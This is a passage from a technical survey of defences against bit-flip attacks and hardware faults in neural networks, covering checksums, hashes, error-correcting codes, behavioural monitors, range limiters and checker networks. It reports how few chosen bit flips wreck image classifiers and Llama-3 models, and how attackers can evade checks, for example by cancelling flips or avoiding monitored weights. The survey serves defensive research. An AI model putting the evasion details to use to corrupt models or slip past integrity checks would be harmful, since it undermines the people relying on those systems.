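These gains don't cover the most vulnerable part of the hardware, the 32-bit register where a layer adds up its products. Most of the register's upper bits normally go unused. If the running total is 1,000 and bit 30 flips, the total becomes more than a billion. Faults this large made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues assumed that the chip protects its 32-bit values by other means. They assumed the same of the control circuits that schedule the work. They also trained each network with the same number of faults that they later used to test it. An engineer could match the two only by knowing the radiation level in advance.

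This training does not teach the network to resist adversarial inputs, because it simulates damage to bits rather than changes to what the image shows. A network trained this way also does not raise an alarm when damage occurs. The best version from Stutz and colleagues misclassifies about a quarter of images after 320 chosen bit flips, up from one in eighteen.

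## Detecting altered weights in memory

Detecting an altered weight ought to be easier than detecting an adversarial input, because the owner knows exactly what every stored weight should be. But comparing every weight with a clean copy each time the network runs would double the weight data that the processor has to read, and the clean copy would need protection too. Practical methods therefore store a short summary of the weights, check only some of the weights, or measure how the network behaves. Each can miss some alterations, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

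### What one flipped bit can do

Developers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, with a scale factor that converts them back to real values. In the usual format, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, while flipping its lowest bit gives 4. A single flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, about half its range.

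How much a flipped bit changes a 32-bit floating-point weight depends on the bit's position. A number in this format has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the hardware stores the exponent with 127 added. The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

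Random bit flips in a network with 8-bit weights are usually harmless. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped up to 64 random bits in ten such networks, and the median accuracy of most of them hardly changed. But these networks keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the constants that an image network adds to each layer's sums. In ResNet18, an image classifier, one random flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip among the 8-bit weights. When all the flips were in high-precision numbers, each of the ten networks fell to the accuracy of random guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median number of flips needed in those runs was at most 24.

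Large language models are also vulnerable. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that flipped ten chosen bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, fell from 71% to 27%. A different attack, with 160 flips, lowered the score from 70% to 37% but was designed to keep the model's text fluent, so a user might notice nothing wrong. For image classifiers, *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and 20 flips reduced a vision transformer's from 85% to 25%.

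### Checksums and hashes

A checksum is a small number computed from a larger set of data. The owner computes it before deployment and stores it somewhere safe, and the device recomputes it later. For example, the weights 5, −20, 33 and 12 sum to 30. If an attacker flips the top bit of 5, the sum becomes −123 − 20 + 33 + 12 = −98, and the mismatch reveals the change. If the attacker also flips the top bit of −20, that weight becomes 108, the sum returns to 30, and the check passes even though two of the four weights are badly wrong.

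*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on sums of this kind. To save space, it stores only two bits per group. The first records whether the sum contains an odd or even number of whole 128s, and the second does the same for 256s. A top-bit flip moves the sum by 128 and reverses the first bit. Two flips in the same direction move the sum by 256 and reverse the second. Flips lower down in a weight often go unnoticed, which is a reasonable trade-off because attackers seldom choose them. All 1,000 flips chosen to attack ResNet-20, a small network, hit a top bit, as did 913 of 1,000 on ResNet-18. An attacker restricted to the next bit down needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and storing a third bit per group covers those flips.

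Two flips in opposite directions still cancel, as in the example. To counter this, RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer, which determines whether to add or subtract each weight. Suppose the key subtracts the second weight. The original sum is then 5 + 20 + 33 + 12 = 70, and after both flips it is −123 − 108 + 33 + 12 = −186. The difference is 256, so the check detects the flips. The key hides from the attacker which pairs cancel. It doesn't make cancelling pairs rarer, because two flips in the same direction now cancel if the key gives their weights opposite signs.

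RADAR also builds each group from weights that lie apart in memory, such as every eighth weight, and keeps the spacing secret. This interleaving tends to put flips that cluster in one part of a layer into different groups, where they can't cancel each other. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the checksum and added ten opposite flips to cancel the original ten. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed close to its usual level with it.

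A hash mixes the data more thoroughly than a sum does. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses the Pearson hash, which works through a layer one weight at a time. At each step it combines a running value with the next weight by "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then looks up the result in a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in a secret shuffled order, and that entry becomes the new running value.

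The hash can be worked out by hand with 2-bit numbers. Suppose the table turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the running value starts at 0. The weights 1, 3 and 2 then give running values of 0, 1 and 1, so the hash is 1. Flipping the top bit of the first weight changes it to 3, which makes the running values 1, 3 and 0, so the hash is 0. Because no two table entries are equal, a wrong running value stays wrong at least until the hash reaches another altered weight. The hash therefore always detects a single altered weight. Altering a second weight can restore the hash, but only if that weight takes one particular value. In this example, the third weight would have to be 0 instead of 2. With 8-bit weights, the chance of hitting the required value is about 1 in 256, and an attacker who doesn't know the order in which the hash reads the weights can't calculate it.

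Intact weights always produce the same checksum or hash, so neither method raises false alarms. This is a large advantage over adversarial-input detectors, whose false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks.

### Which weights to check

Hashing every layer takes time, so HASHTAG covers only the layers where reversing a weight's sign would do the most harm. Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six networks 50 times. Hashing one layer was enough to catch every attack on AlexNet and VGG11, while MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five. They did not design the attacks to avoid the hashed layers, but a better-informed attacker might avoid them. The table and hash take 257 bytes per layer, so covering all of MobileNetV2 would need less than 14 kilobytes, but the running time grows with the number of weights.

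Predicting where flips will land is also unreliable. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-20 three times using different sample images, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. Their defence plants weak points for the attacker to find. It picks a few of the network's units, typically doubles their outputs, and halves the weights that carry those outputs to the next layer. If a unit outputs 3 and the next weight is 10, the change turns 3 × 10 into 6 × 5, and the product is still 30. But flipping the top bit of either weight lowers it by 128, which lowers the product by 384 in the original network and by 768 in the altered one. An attacker looking for the most damaging bits is therefore likely to choose the halved weights, and the device needs to check only those.

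With the planted weights, the defence detected every attack on six networks, including four types of attack by attackers who knew how it worked but not where the weights were. Planting the weights lowered clean accuracy by up to about two points. An attacker who knows their locations can avoid them completely. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that makes some of the remaining weights less sensitive. On ResNet-20, it raised the number of flips that such an attacker needs from 14 to as many as 243, but the attack still goes undetected.

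Planted weights would also do little against an attacker who isn't looking for the most damaging 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues found that random flips among the high-precision numbers were enough to ruin a network. RADAR's checksums don't cover those numbers either, only the 8-bit weights. But the high-precision numbers make up less than 10% of the parameter bits in the convolutional networks the group tested and less than 0.04% in the language models, so hashing all of them should take little compute.

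Other data in memory can matter as much as the weights. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program chooses between two paths, in a compiled mathematics library that neural networks rely on. Of these reversals, 148 caused crashes or timeouts, and 85 lowered the accuracy of an image classifier while the program kept running. A checksum over the weights would have missed all 85. *BitShield* reports that existing bit-flip defences also failed to protect networks compiled into standalone programs.

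### Repairing the damage

HASHTAG doesn't repair the network, so after an alarm the owner has to take it out of service and reload its weights from a trusted source. RADAR keeps the network running by setting every weight in the suspect group to zero. In the four-weight example, this discards the correct weights 33 and 12, but it still helps because most weights are small and 0 is much closer to the original 5 than −123 is. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing restored it to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.33% with groups of 128, which need four times as many stored checksums.

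NeuroPots keeps a clean copy of the planted weights in protected memory and uses it to overwrite the damaged ones, but it does not repair bit flips elsewhere. Accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the original in about 90% of cases for two standard attacks and 85% for a third, which works within the limits of real memory chips. Against attackers who knew how the defence worked, the recovery rate was between 75% and 82%.

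An error-correcting code can restore the exact weights without a full copy. It adds check bits to a block of data, and a decoder uses them to work out which bits have changed, provided not too many have. Ordinary error-correcting memory stores the check bits separately, and an attacker can defeat it by flipping several bits in the same word. SANAI uses a stronger code and takes no extra memory, because it stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in the least sensitive layers, where small changes hardly affect accuracy. For language models, it combines the top four bits of each of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, with 88 check bits, and can correct up to 12 errors in the block.

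With these numbers, an attacker who flips only top bits can cause at most 12 errors in a block of 12 weights. The decoder can therefore repair the protected layers no matter how many weights the attacker changes, if the check bits are intact. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoder restored the original MMLU score after 1.17 million flips. To defeat the code, an attacker must flip at least two bits in some weight and concentrate the errors in one block.

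A secret key makes that harder by determining which weights share a block. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with a lighter version of SANAI that corrects up to four errors per block. They flipped 500 chosen bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When neighbouring weights shared a block, 22 blocks had more than four errors and accuracy was 10.1%. When the key scattered the weights, the same flips put at most three errors in any block, and accuracy after repair was 94.9%.

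The code corrects errors only in the weights it covers. In a test on ImageNet, SANAI covered 10% of ResNet-18's weights and corrected every error there, but bit flips in the other weights kept accuracy at 1.5%. SANAI can cover at most about 48% of a network, because the check bits have to fit in the remaining layers. Its best-known result, near-normal accuracy with 12% of bits wrong, also assumes that errors fall only in the protected layers. When errors also hit the layers that hold the check bits, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with about 95% for the undamaged network.

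### Monitoring the network's behaviour

BARE-AI measures the outputs of each layer rather than inspecting the stored weights. It adds counters to the chip that runs the network. Unlike the general performance counters in ordinary processors, these are built to record statistics such as the average output and the share of outputs close to zero. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with a profile recorded before deployment, because a badly altered weight should shift the statistics of its own layer and later ones.

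The size of the change therefore matters more than it does for a hash. For 32-bit weights, BARE-AI detected 95% to 98% of flips in exponent bits, 90% to 93% in sign bits, and 70% to 75% in fraction bits. The lower rate for fraction bits is tolerable because those flips usually do little damage. False alarms are a more serious problem. The false-alarm rate was 3% to 4% in most tests. If 3% applies to each image, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would set off 54 false alarms a minute. An unusual scene might also shift the statistics, and Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of ordinary changes in the input to future work.

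Their detection and overhead figures also describe different detectors. They measured detection in software on a graphics processor, using three classifiers together, but estimated overhead from a chip design with one much smaller network, which may detect less.

BARE-AI's repair step resets any weight far from its layer's average to that average, with mixed results. An attack of 100 flips lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 67.3% to 22%, and repair raised it only to 27%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives two accuracies after repair, 94.1% and 46.9%, for what appears to be the same attack. The lower figure is more believable because the higher one exceeds the undamaged network's 93.1%.

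| Defence | What it checks | When | Detection | Added cost | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 2-bit checksum for each group of weights | Whenever weights leave main memory | About 96% of flips (ResNet-18) | 1.8% to 5.3% more time, up to 8.2 KB | Sets the group to zero |
| HASHTAG | Hash of one to five layers | Every run | 100% of attacks | Under 1% more time, up to 1.3 KB | Warns only |
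| NeuroPots | Sums of planted weights | Every run | 100% of attacks | 1.1% to 9.7% more time, up to 1.3% more storage | Restores planted weights from a copy |
| SANAI | Error-correcting code over the top bits of sensitive layers | As weights load | 20 of 20 trials with 1 to 100 flips | No extra memory; hardware checker adds 0.41% to chip area | Software repairs; hardware checker only warns |
| BARE-AI | Statistics of layer outputs | During each run | 88% to 98% for image models, 74% to 95% for language models | About 10% more time, under 3% more energy | Resets outlying weights |

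RADAR's detection rate looks lower than HASHTAG's partly because it is the share of individual flips caught, not the share of attacks. Catching one flip out of ten is enough for a warning, although every missed flip still matters for repair. In a simulated layer of 512 weights with ten random top-bit flips, RADAR missed all ten flips in about one of every 100,000 rounds when each group held 32 weights.

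### The delay before the next check

These detection rates don't measure how long a damaged network runs before the next check. If a device checks its weights once an hour, an alteration made at a random moment stays in place for half an hour on average, and a network that processes 30 frames a second produces 54,000 outputs in that time. Liu and colleagues cite an attack in which 13 bit flips reduced a network to random guessing within 66 seconds, and Abumandour and colleagues needed 24 to 32 seconds on a real server. Even a check once a minute could therefore come after the attack has succeeded.

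With the faster methods, there is little reason not to check every run. On a small graphics processor, ResNet18 takes 198.5 milliseconds to classify an image and HASHTAG takes 0.7 milliseconds to check the network, an overhead of 0.35%. Checking only every hundredth run would remove nearly all of that overhead, but would leave up to 99 answers in a row, about 20 seconds' worth, unchecked.

Checking the weights on every run can still leave a gap. HASHTAG computes its hashes in parallel with the network, so the device may read the same weight twice, once for the hash and once for the answer. If a bit flips between the two reads, the answer can be wrong even though the hash matches, and the alarm comes only on the next run. RADAR and SANAI's hardware checker avoid this by checking weights on their way from memory to the arithmetic units. However, RADAR checks each weight only when it is loaded.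 Li and colleagues suggest reducing the overhead by loading each weight once and using it for many inputs, but then a single check must cover all those inputs. Rowhammer can't flip bits in the on-chip memory that holds the weights during that time, but a particle strike can.

An alarm may also arrive after the device has acted on the answer. If a car brakes before the hash comparison finishes, the alarm can only mark the decision as suspect. Holding each answer until the check passes prevents this, and with HASHTAG the delay would be a millisecond or two at most. With slower or less frequent checks, the device needs to record its answers, because every answer since the last successful check is in doubt.

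In a network that keeps learning after deployment, a flipped bit can go undetected permanently. Each update changes the weights, so the device has to compute new checksums or hashes. If a bit flips after the last check but before the device computes the new values, the damaged weight becomes part of the reference, and later checks will not detect it. Verifying the old weights immediately before each update leaves less time for this to happen, but a flip during the update can still go undetected.

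## Detecting errors during computation

A network with intact weights can still give a wrong answer if the processor multiplies or adds incorrectly during a run. In the two-weight classifier, a single product of 0 instead of 2 was enough to change the answer. A hash of the weights can't reveal this error because the weights haven't changed. The error is also harder to catch than a value that jumps to a billion, because 0 is an ordinary product and the resulting −1 is an ordinary score.

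Engineers call an error silent data corruption if the program keeps running and gives no warning. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that such errors get past error-correcting codes. The codes protect stored data, but these errors arise in the circuits that do the calculations.

### Silent errors in data centres

The best-known rates of silent data corruption come from training runs, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version used about 16,000 graphics processors. Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's figure equals one interruption per 144,000 processor-days, or about one every 400 years per processor. The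 true error rate must be higher, because the count includes only errors that someone noticed and traced.

The errors are probably concentrated in a few defective machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet is affected. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors, and ran each in step with a healthy machine doing the same work. Three of the defective machines made no errors in a test of individual layers. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

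Even so, the training loss on all 15 machines looked the same as on a healthy one, while the weights gradually drifted away from the healthy machine's. The damage was sometimes severe when the machines fine-tuned an existing language model. One machine produced models that scored zero on two of six question-answering tasks. Operators of a deployed network have even less information for detecting errors than a training team, since they usually don't know the correct answers to new inputs.

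Defective machines are hard to obtain, so most studies inject simulated faults, typically by flipping one random bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) instead reports a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a production-class graphics processor, which took over three million simulator hours. Some faults turned a result into infinity, "not a number" or zero, as in the two-weight example. Of the faults that flipped bits, only a minority flipped just one, so detection rates measured with single bit flips may not carry over to real hardware.

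### Repeating the computation

The most direct check is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. If two runs give 0 and 2 for the same product, at least one is wrong, and if a third gives 2, the majority vote is 2. Triple modular redundancy is the standard design with three copies and a vote. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* lists it as covering 100% of faults with 200% overhead, in a comparison of methods for momentary faults. Repetition catches plausible errors as easily as implausible ones, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether a value looks reasonable.

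Running the network twice can take too long. In an example from the same paper, a car has to process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds, and its network takes 25.5. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds, about 29% of a run, so a second full run on the same processor doesn't fit. Developers can repeat only the most vulnerable parts of the network, but the method of this kind that the paper compares covers about 60% of harmful faults and adds 30% more computation.

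A permanent defect may also produce exactly the same error in a second run on the same processor, so the two wrong answers match. Running the copies on different processors avoids this if healthy processors give identical results. They don't always, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and their healthy machines then agreed exactly.

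One proposal for training is to add a "shadow" copy that repeats the work of a different worker at each step. With 100 workers, the shadow adds 1% to the hardware and checks each worker about once every 100 steps. An operator of deployed networks could similarly rerun a sample of queries on a second machine. That would find a machine that errs often, but it would leave most answers unchecked and could easily miss a short burst of errors.

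*TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes only the part of each attention layer that determines which words to relate to each other, and adds a second check called the Residual Gain Guard. In tests on two small language models, the recomputation caught every injected error that directly hit that part. Together, the two checks caught 71% of all errors injected into the forward pass of one model and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. When each fault corrupted only 10 values, these rates fell to 43% and 41%.

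### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, and a checksum can test one without repeating it. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, traces the method to Huang and Abraham in 1984. Engineers call it algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take two small matrices and their product:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

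The columns of A sum to (4, 6). Multiplying these sums by B gives (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72). The columns of the product must have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a bit flip turns 22 into 86, the second column sums to 136 and the check fails.

A second checksum can locate the error, as *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains. The first row of the product should sum to 41 but now sums to 105, which is 64 too high. The second checksum counts the first column once and the second column twice. For this row it should be 19 + 2 × 22 = 63 but is 191, which is 128 too high. Dividing 128 by 64 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 64 from the 86 there restores the correct value, 22. The method assumes at most one error per row, since opposite errors can cancel, as they can in a checksum over weights.

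Checksums add little arithmetic. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices A and B, multiplying the column sums of A by B takes 1/4,096 as many multiplications as the full product. The delay in practice is larger, and Gao and colleagues measured an average of 11.98% on Ascend AI chips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checksums require extra memory accesses, and that moving data to and from memory is already the main bottleneck when language models generate text. It therefore proposes protecting only selected layers and relying on the others to absorb small errors.

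Since a deployed network's weights don't change, the owner can compute the row sums of each weight matrix before release and store them safely. The check then also catches many changes to the weights in memory. If the device instead computes the sums from the weights in its memory, an altered weight affects both sides of the comparison equally and the check still passes.

With whole numbers, the check is exact. It catches an error that turns 22 into 23 as reliably as one that turns it into 86, and a correct calculation never raises an alarm. Floating-point numbers are harder to check because of rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a processor rounds after every addition, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 from left to right but 258 if it adds the two 1s first. The two sides of a checksum add the same numbers in different orders, so they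 can disagree even when the chip is working correctly, and the monitor needs a threshold for how large a difference to treat as an error.

The classical threshold comes from a bound on rounding error that holds only if Ku is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of one operation. For K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers and about 32 with bfloat16. Ma and colleagues got false alarms on healthy machines when they used the classical threshold with bfloat16.

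With 32-bit numbers the false alarms stopped, but the check flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 defective machines. Ma and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the errors were small compared with the threshold, the extra checking lowered the load on the chips and so made errors rarer, and some errors occurred outside the matrix multiplications. This result is the most worrying one for checksums because it is the only one here from hardware known to be faulty.

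Khosla replaced the theoretical threshold with a measured one. He ran 20,000 multiplications of random matrices on a healthy processor, recorded about 80 million differences between the two sides, and extrapolated to a threshold that correct multiplications should exceed once in a million times. A language model with 32 layers and seven weight multiplications per layer would then raise a false alarm about once in 4,500 runs, which adds little computation if the response is to redo one multiplication.

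To test detection, he flipped bits in the computed product. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target he had set before collecting data. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits, which change a value by about 3% at most. At first, his code also missed some of the largest errors because they made the checksum difference infinite or undefined, and the threshold comparison then wrongly returned "no fault". Any monitor that compares a score with a threshold needs a separate test for such values.

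Gao and colleagues calculate a threshold for each multiplication from the averages and extremes of the matrices. They report catching every flip in the top five of bfloat16's eight exponent bits, with no false alarms. Khosla's lower figure is compatible with this because it also includes the bottom three bits, where a flip can change a value by as little as a factor of two. Gao and colleagues object to measured thresholds because they may not suit other data, and Khosla's was measured with one kind of random matrix on one model of processor. They also recommend checking each result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits, which makes the check about 1,000 times finer but requires changes to the multiplication program.

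A checksum also stops working at the functions between multiplications. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. It turns 3 and −5 into 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but it turns the sum of the original numbers, −2, into 0. Applying ReLU to a sum therefore needn't give the sum of the individual outputs. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) extends the checksum to the final multiplication in an attention layer, but errors in other operations need a different check.

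### Limits on activation values

A simpler method limits how large the values inside a network can get. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector* introduced Ranger, which first runs about 20% of the training data through the network and records the largest value each activation layer (such as a ReLU layer) produces as that layer's bound. In use, it replaces any value above the bound with the bound itself. The bounds settle quickly as more data is added. On 50,000 new images, values in one large network exceeded them in only five cases.

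The method relies on large errors growing more than small ones as they pass through the network. For example, a later weight of 3 turns an error of 1,000 into 3,000 but an error of 1 into only 3. Errors that change the final answer therefore tend to be large from the start, and clipping reduces them to a size the network can often tolerate. In one example from the paper, a fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and with Ranger the angle was 156.91°.

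Ranger must also bound the operations that follow an activation layer. For example, if the bound is 10 after one activation layer and 1,000 after the next, a fault between them could turn 2 into 1,026. Checking only the activation layers would reduce this to 1,000, which is still far too large. Ranger therefore applies the first bound to simple operations such as pooling, which combine neighbouring values without making them larger. This reduces the value to 10.

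Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44% across six image classifiers, and from 23.76% to 2.49% across two steering networks. It added 0.53% to the arithmetic and did not lower accuracy without faults. Each test run flipped one random bit in the output of an operation, using 32-bit fixed-point numbers and leaving memory intact. The tests excluded the last layer, whose values directly determine the answer. With two to five flips per run, Ranger still reduced the average for two of the classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%.

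Clipping to the bound works better than resetting to zero. Resetting out-of-range values to zero in one network made it give wrong answers for three of five inputs, probably because a legitimately large value carries a strong signal. Another proposal replaces ReLU with tanh, whose output never exceeds 1. In the paper's comparison, this prevented only about 32% of harmful faults, against 97% for Ranger, because it has no effect on faults that occur after the function.

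A range limiter does not correct errors that stay within its bounds. With an upper bound of 10, it does not change the result of a fault that turns 2 into 9 or 0. Clipped values are usually still wrong. If a fault turns 2 into 1,026, the limiter reduces it to 10, not 2. A classifier often tolerates this because it needs only the right label to have the highest score, but a steering angle has to be accurate. Lowering the upper bound catches more errors. For one steering network, setting the bound at the 99.9th percentile of recorded values instead of the maximum reduced the share of faults that shifted the angle by more than 120° from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the network's average error without faults from 2.65° to 2.88°.

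Limits are less useful in 8-bit networks, where a flipped bit often leaves the resulting values within the usual range. The paper on Ranger says the method should also work with 8-bit numbers but doesn't test it. In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested an alarm that goes off when any value exceeds the normal range by 10%. In 8-bit networks with random bit flips, it caught 3% to 13% of the faults that changed the answer.

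### A small checker network

DeepDyve runs a much smaller checker network on the same input as the main network. If their labels match, the device accepts the label. If they differ, the main network runs again and the device accepts the new label, whether or not it matches the checker's. The checker doesn't need to be as accurate as the main network, because it only has to produce the same label on most ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues train it to imitate the main network's outputs, including its mistakes.

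Most of the extra computation comes from ordinary disagreements between the networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks' predictions matched on 91.62% of images, so 8.38% needed a second run. The checker added about 0.8%, for a total of 9.18%. A larger checker would reduce disagreements but require more computation for every image. Developers can also merge labels that the checker often mixes up, such as "cat" and "dog" into "pet". This avoids some reruns, but the checker can then no longer detect a fault that changes a prediction from "cat" to "dog".

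The faults are bit flips in an 8-bit network, either random or chosen by an attacker, that disappear before the second run. The table gives the share of answer-changing faults that each method caught, with all mistakes weighted equally. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Dataset | DeepDyve's extra computation | DeepDyve, random flips | DeepDyve, chosen flips | Range alarm, random flips | Range alarm, chosen flips |
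|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.11% | 75.94% | 97.85% | 9.12% | 44.48% |
| GTSRB | 2.56% | 94.93% | 99.21% | 3.15% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.42% | 80.79% | 99.63% | 13.01% | 98.95% |
| TinyImageNet | 36.84% | 82.98% | 99.98% | 12.65% | 99.92% |

The paper's headline claim is that DeepDyve removes 90% of the risk at around 10% overhead. In the table, only the traffic-sign results meet that standard for random faults. CIFAR-100 also reached it, with 90.66% of the risk removed at 9.88% overhead, but only after Li and colleagues gave zero importance to mistakes on the 75% of classes that the main network recognised least precisely. They argue that such classes are not worth protecting in a safety-critical system. That may be reasonable for some products, but the CIFAR-100 figure then ignores mistakes on most classes, so it measures a different kind of protection.

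DeepDyve catches bit flips chosen by an attacker more easily than random ones because an attacker seeking maximum damage changes the network's values more. Random faults more often produce plausible mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the most common mistake was confusing cats with dogs, and the small checker network is likely to be unsure about the same images. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to make both networks give the same wrong answer, which is difficult with imprecise flips. They did not test an attack that aims for labels the checker confuses.

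The second run also corrects an error only if the fault that caused it has disappeared by then. Li and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare, so an attacker couldn't repeat it between two runs. But a flipped weight usually stays in memory, so the second run would give the same wrong answer and the device would accept it. Checking a hash of the weights before the second run would detect the flipped weight.

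### Reference inputs and activation rates

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2021) presents two detectors that need neither retraining nor a second network. The first stores a reference image and the network's 1,000 output probabilities for it. The device later reruns the image and raises an alarm if any probability has changed. An intact network always gives the same result, so there are no false alarms.

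The second detector measures the percentage of units in each layer that are active, meaning that their output is above zero. It learns the average rate and standard deviation from 1,000 images, and typically raises an alarm when a rate is more than three standard deviations from the average. A fault disturbs the rates in later layers more than the rate in its own layer, so faults near the end of the network are harder to detect.

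Köylü and colleagues tested both detectors by changing one, five or ten random weights or biases (the constants a network adds to its sums) in three image classifiers. They report coverage typically above 96% for both, but they count an undetected fault as covered if it doesn't make the answer wrong. A single fault in AlexNet made the top answer wrong in only 1.7% of runs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have 98.3% coverage. The activation detector had 99.2%, so it caught only about half of the harmful faults.

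The same calculation gives a higher detection rate for ten faults. These made 14% of AlexNet's answers wrong. With 96.9% coverage, the detector missed 3.1 of those 14 percentage points, so it caught about 78% of the wrong answers. In GoogleNet, a deeper network, it caught about 94%. The detector raised false alarms on 1.6% to 3.8% of undamaged runs.

The reference-image detector caught nearly every harmful fault and many harmless ones, for a total of 64% to 84% of all single faults. But running the reference image after every real input doubles the computation, and the check can only find faults that are still present when it runs, so it suits altered weights better than momentary errors. Köylü and colleagues suggest running the activation detector all the time, which adds under 2% to the running time, and using the reference image to confirm its alarms. This removes the false alarms, but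 it also dismisses correct alarms about momentary errors, such as a single miscalculated product, because the error is gone by the time the reference image runs.

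## Detecting adversarial inputs

Hardware fault checks miss adversarial inputs because the hardware is working correctly. The weights match their hash, the checksums balance, and a second processor gives the same wrong answer. A detector has to look for signs of the attack in the network's predictions, its internal values, the chip's power draw, or earlier inputs. Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade detection, and an attacker who knows how the detector works should evade it more often.

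### Predictions on simplified inputs

An adversarial change often depends on fine detail that a slightly coarser image would lose. Feature squeezing therefore makes a few simplified copies of each input image, by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the original and the copies through the network. It flags the input as adversarial if the predicted probabilities for any copy differ too much from those for the original.

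This example uses the two-weight classifier and simplifies by rounding to whole numbers. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns a score into a probability of "yes". The distance in the last column is the change in the probability of "yes" plus the change in the probability of "no".

| Input | Probability of "yes" | Rounded input | Probability of "yes" after rounding | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
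| (1.2, 1), normal | 0.80 | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| (0.6, 1.4), adversarial | 0.45 | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| (0.4, 1.6), adversarial, larger change | 0.31 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the detector catches the smaller adversarial change because rounding removes it. It misses the larger one because the change remains after rounding, so the output is "no" both before and after.

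A natural way to set the threshold is to run normal images through the detector and choose a level that only a small share of them, such as 5%, exceed. This requires no adversarial images. The detector mainly adds computation, since the network must run on every simplified copy as well as the original, so three copies quadruple the number of runs.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared feature squeezing with other detectors. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught at least 98% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that works, and flagged 4.9% of normal images. But it caught only 21% of images from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from a version that takes many small steps. On ImageNet, the rates for these two attacks were 43% and 64%. One reason may be that larger changes survive the simplification, as in the toy example. Ma and colleagues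 blame simplifications that don't suit colour images, and say that finding good ones is an unsolved problem.

### Unusual activations

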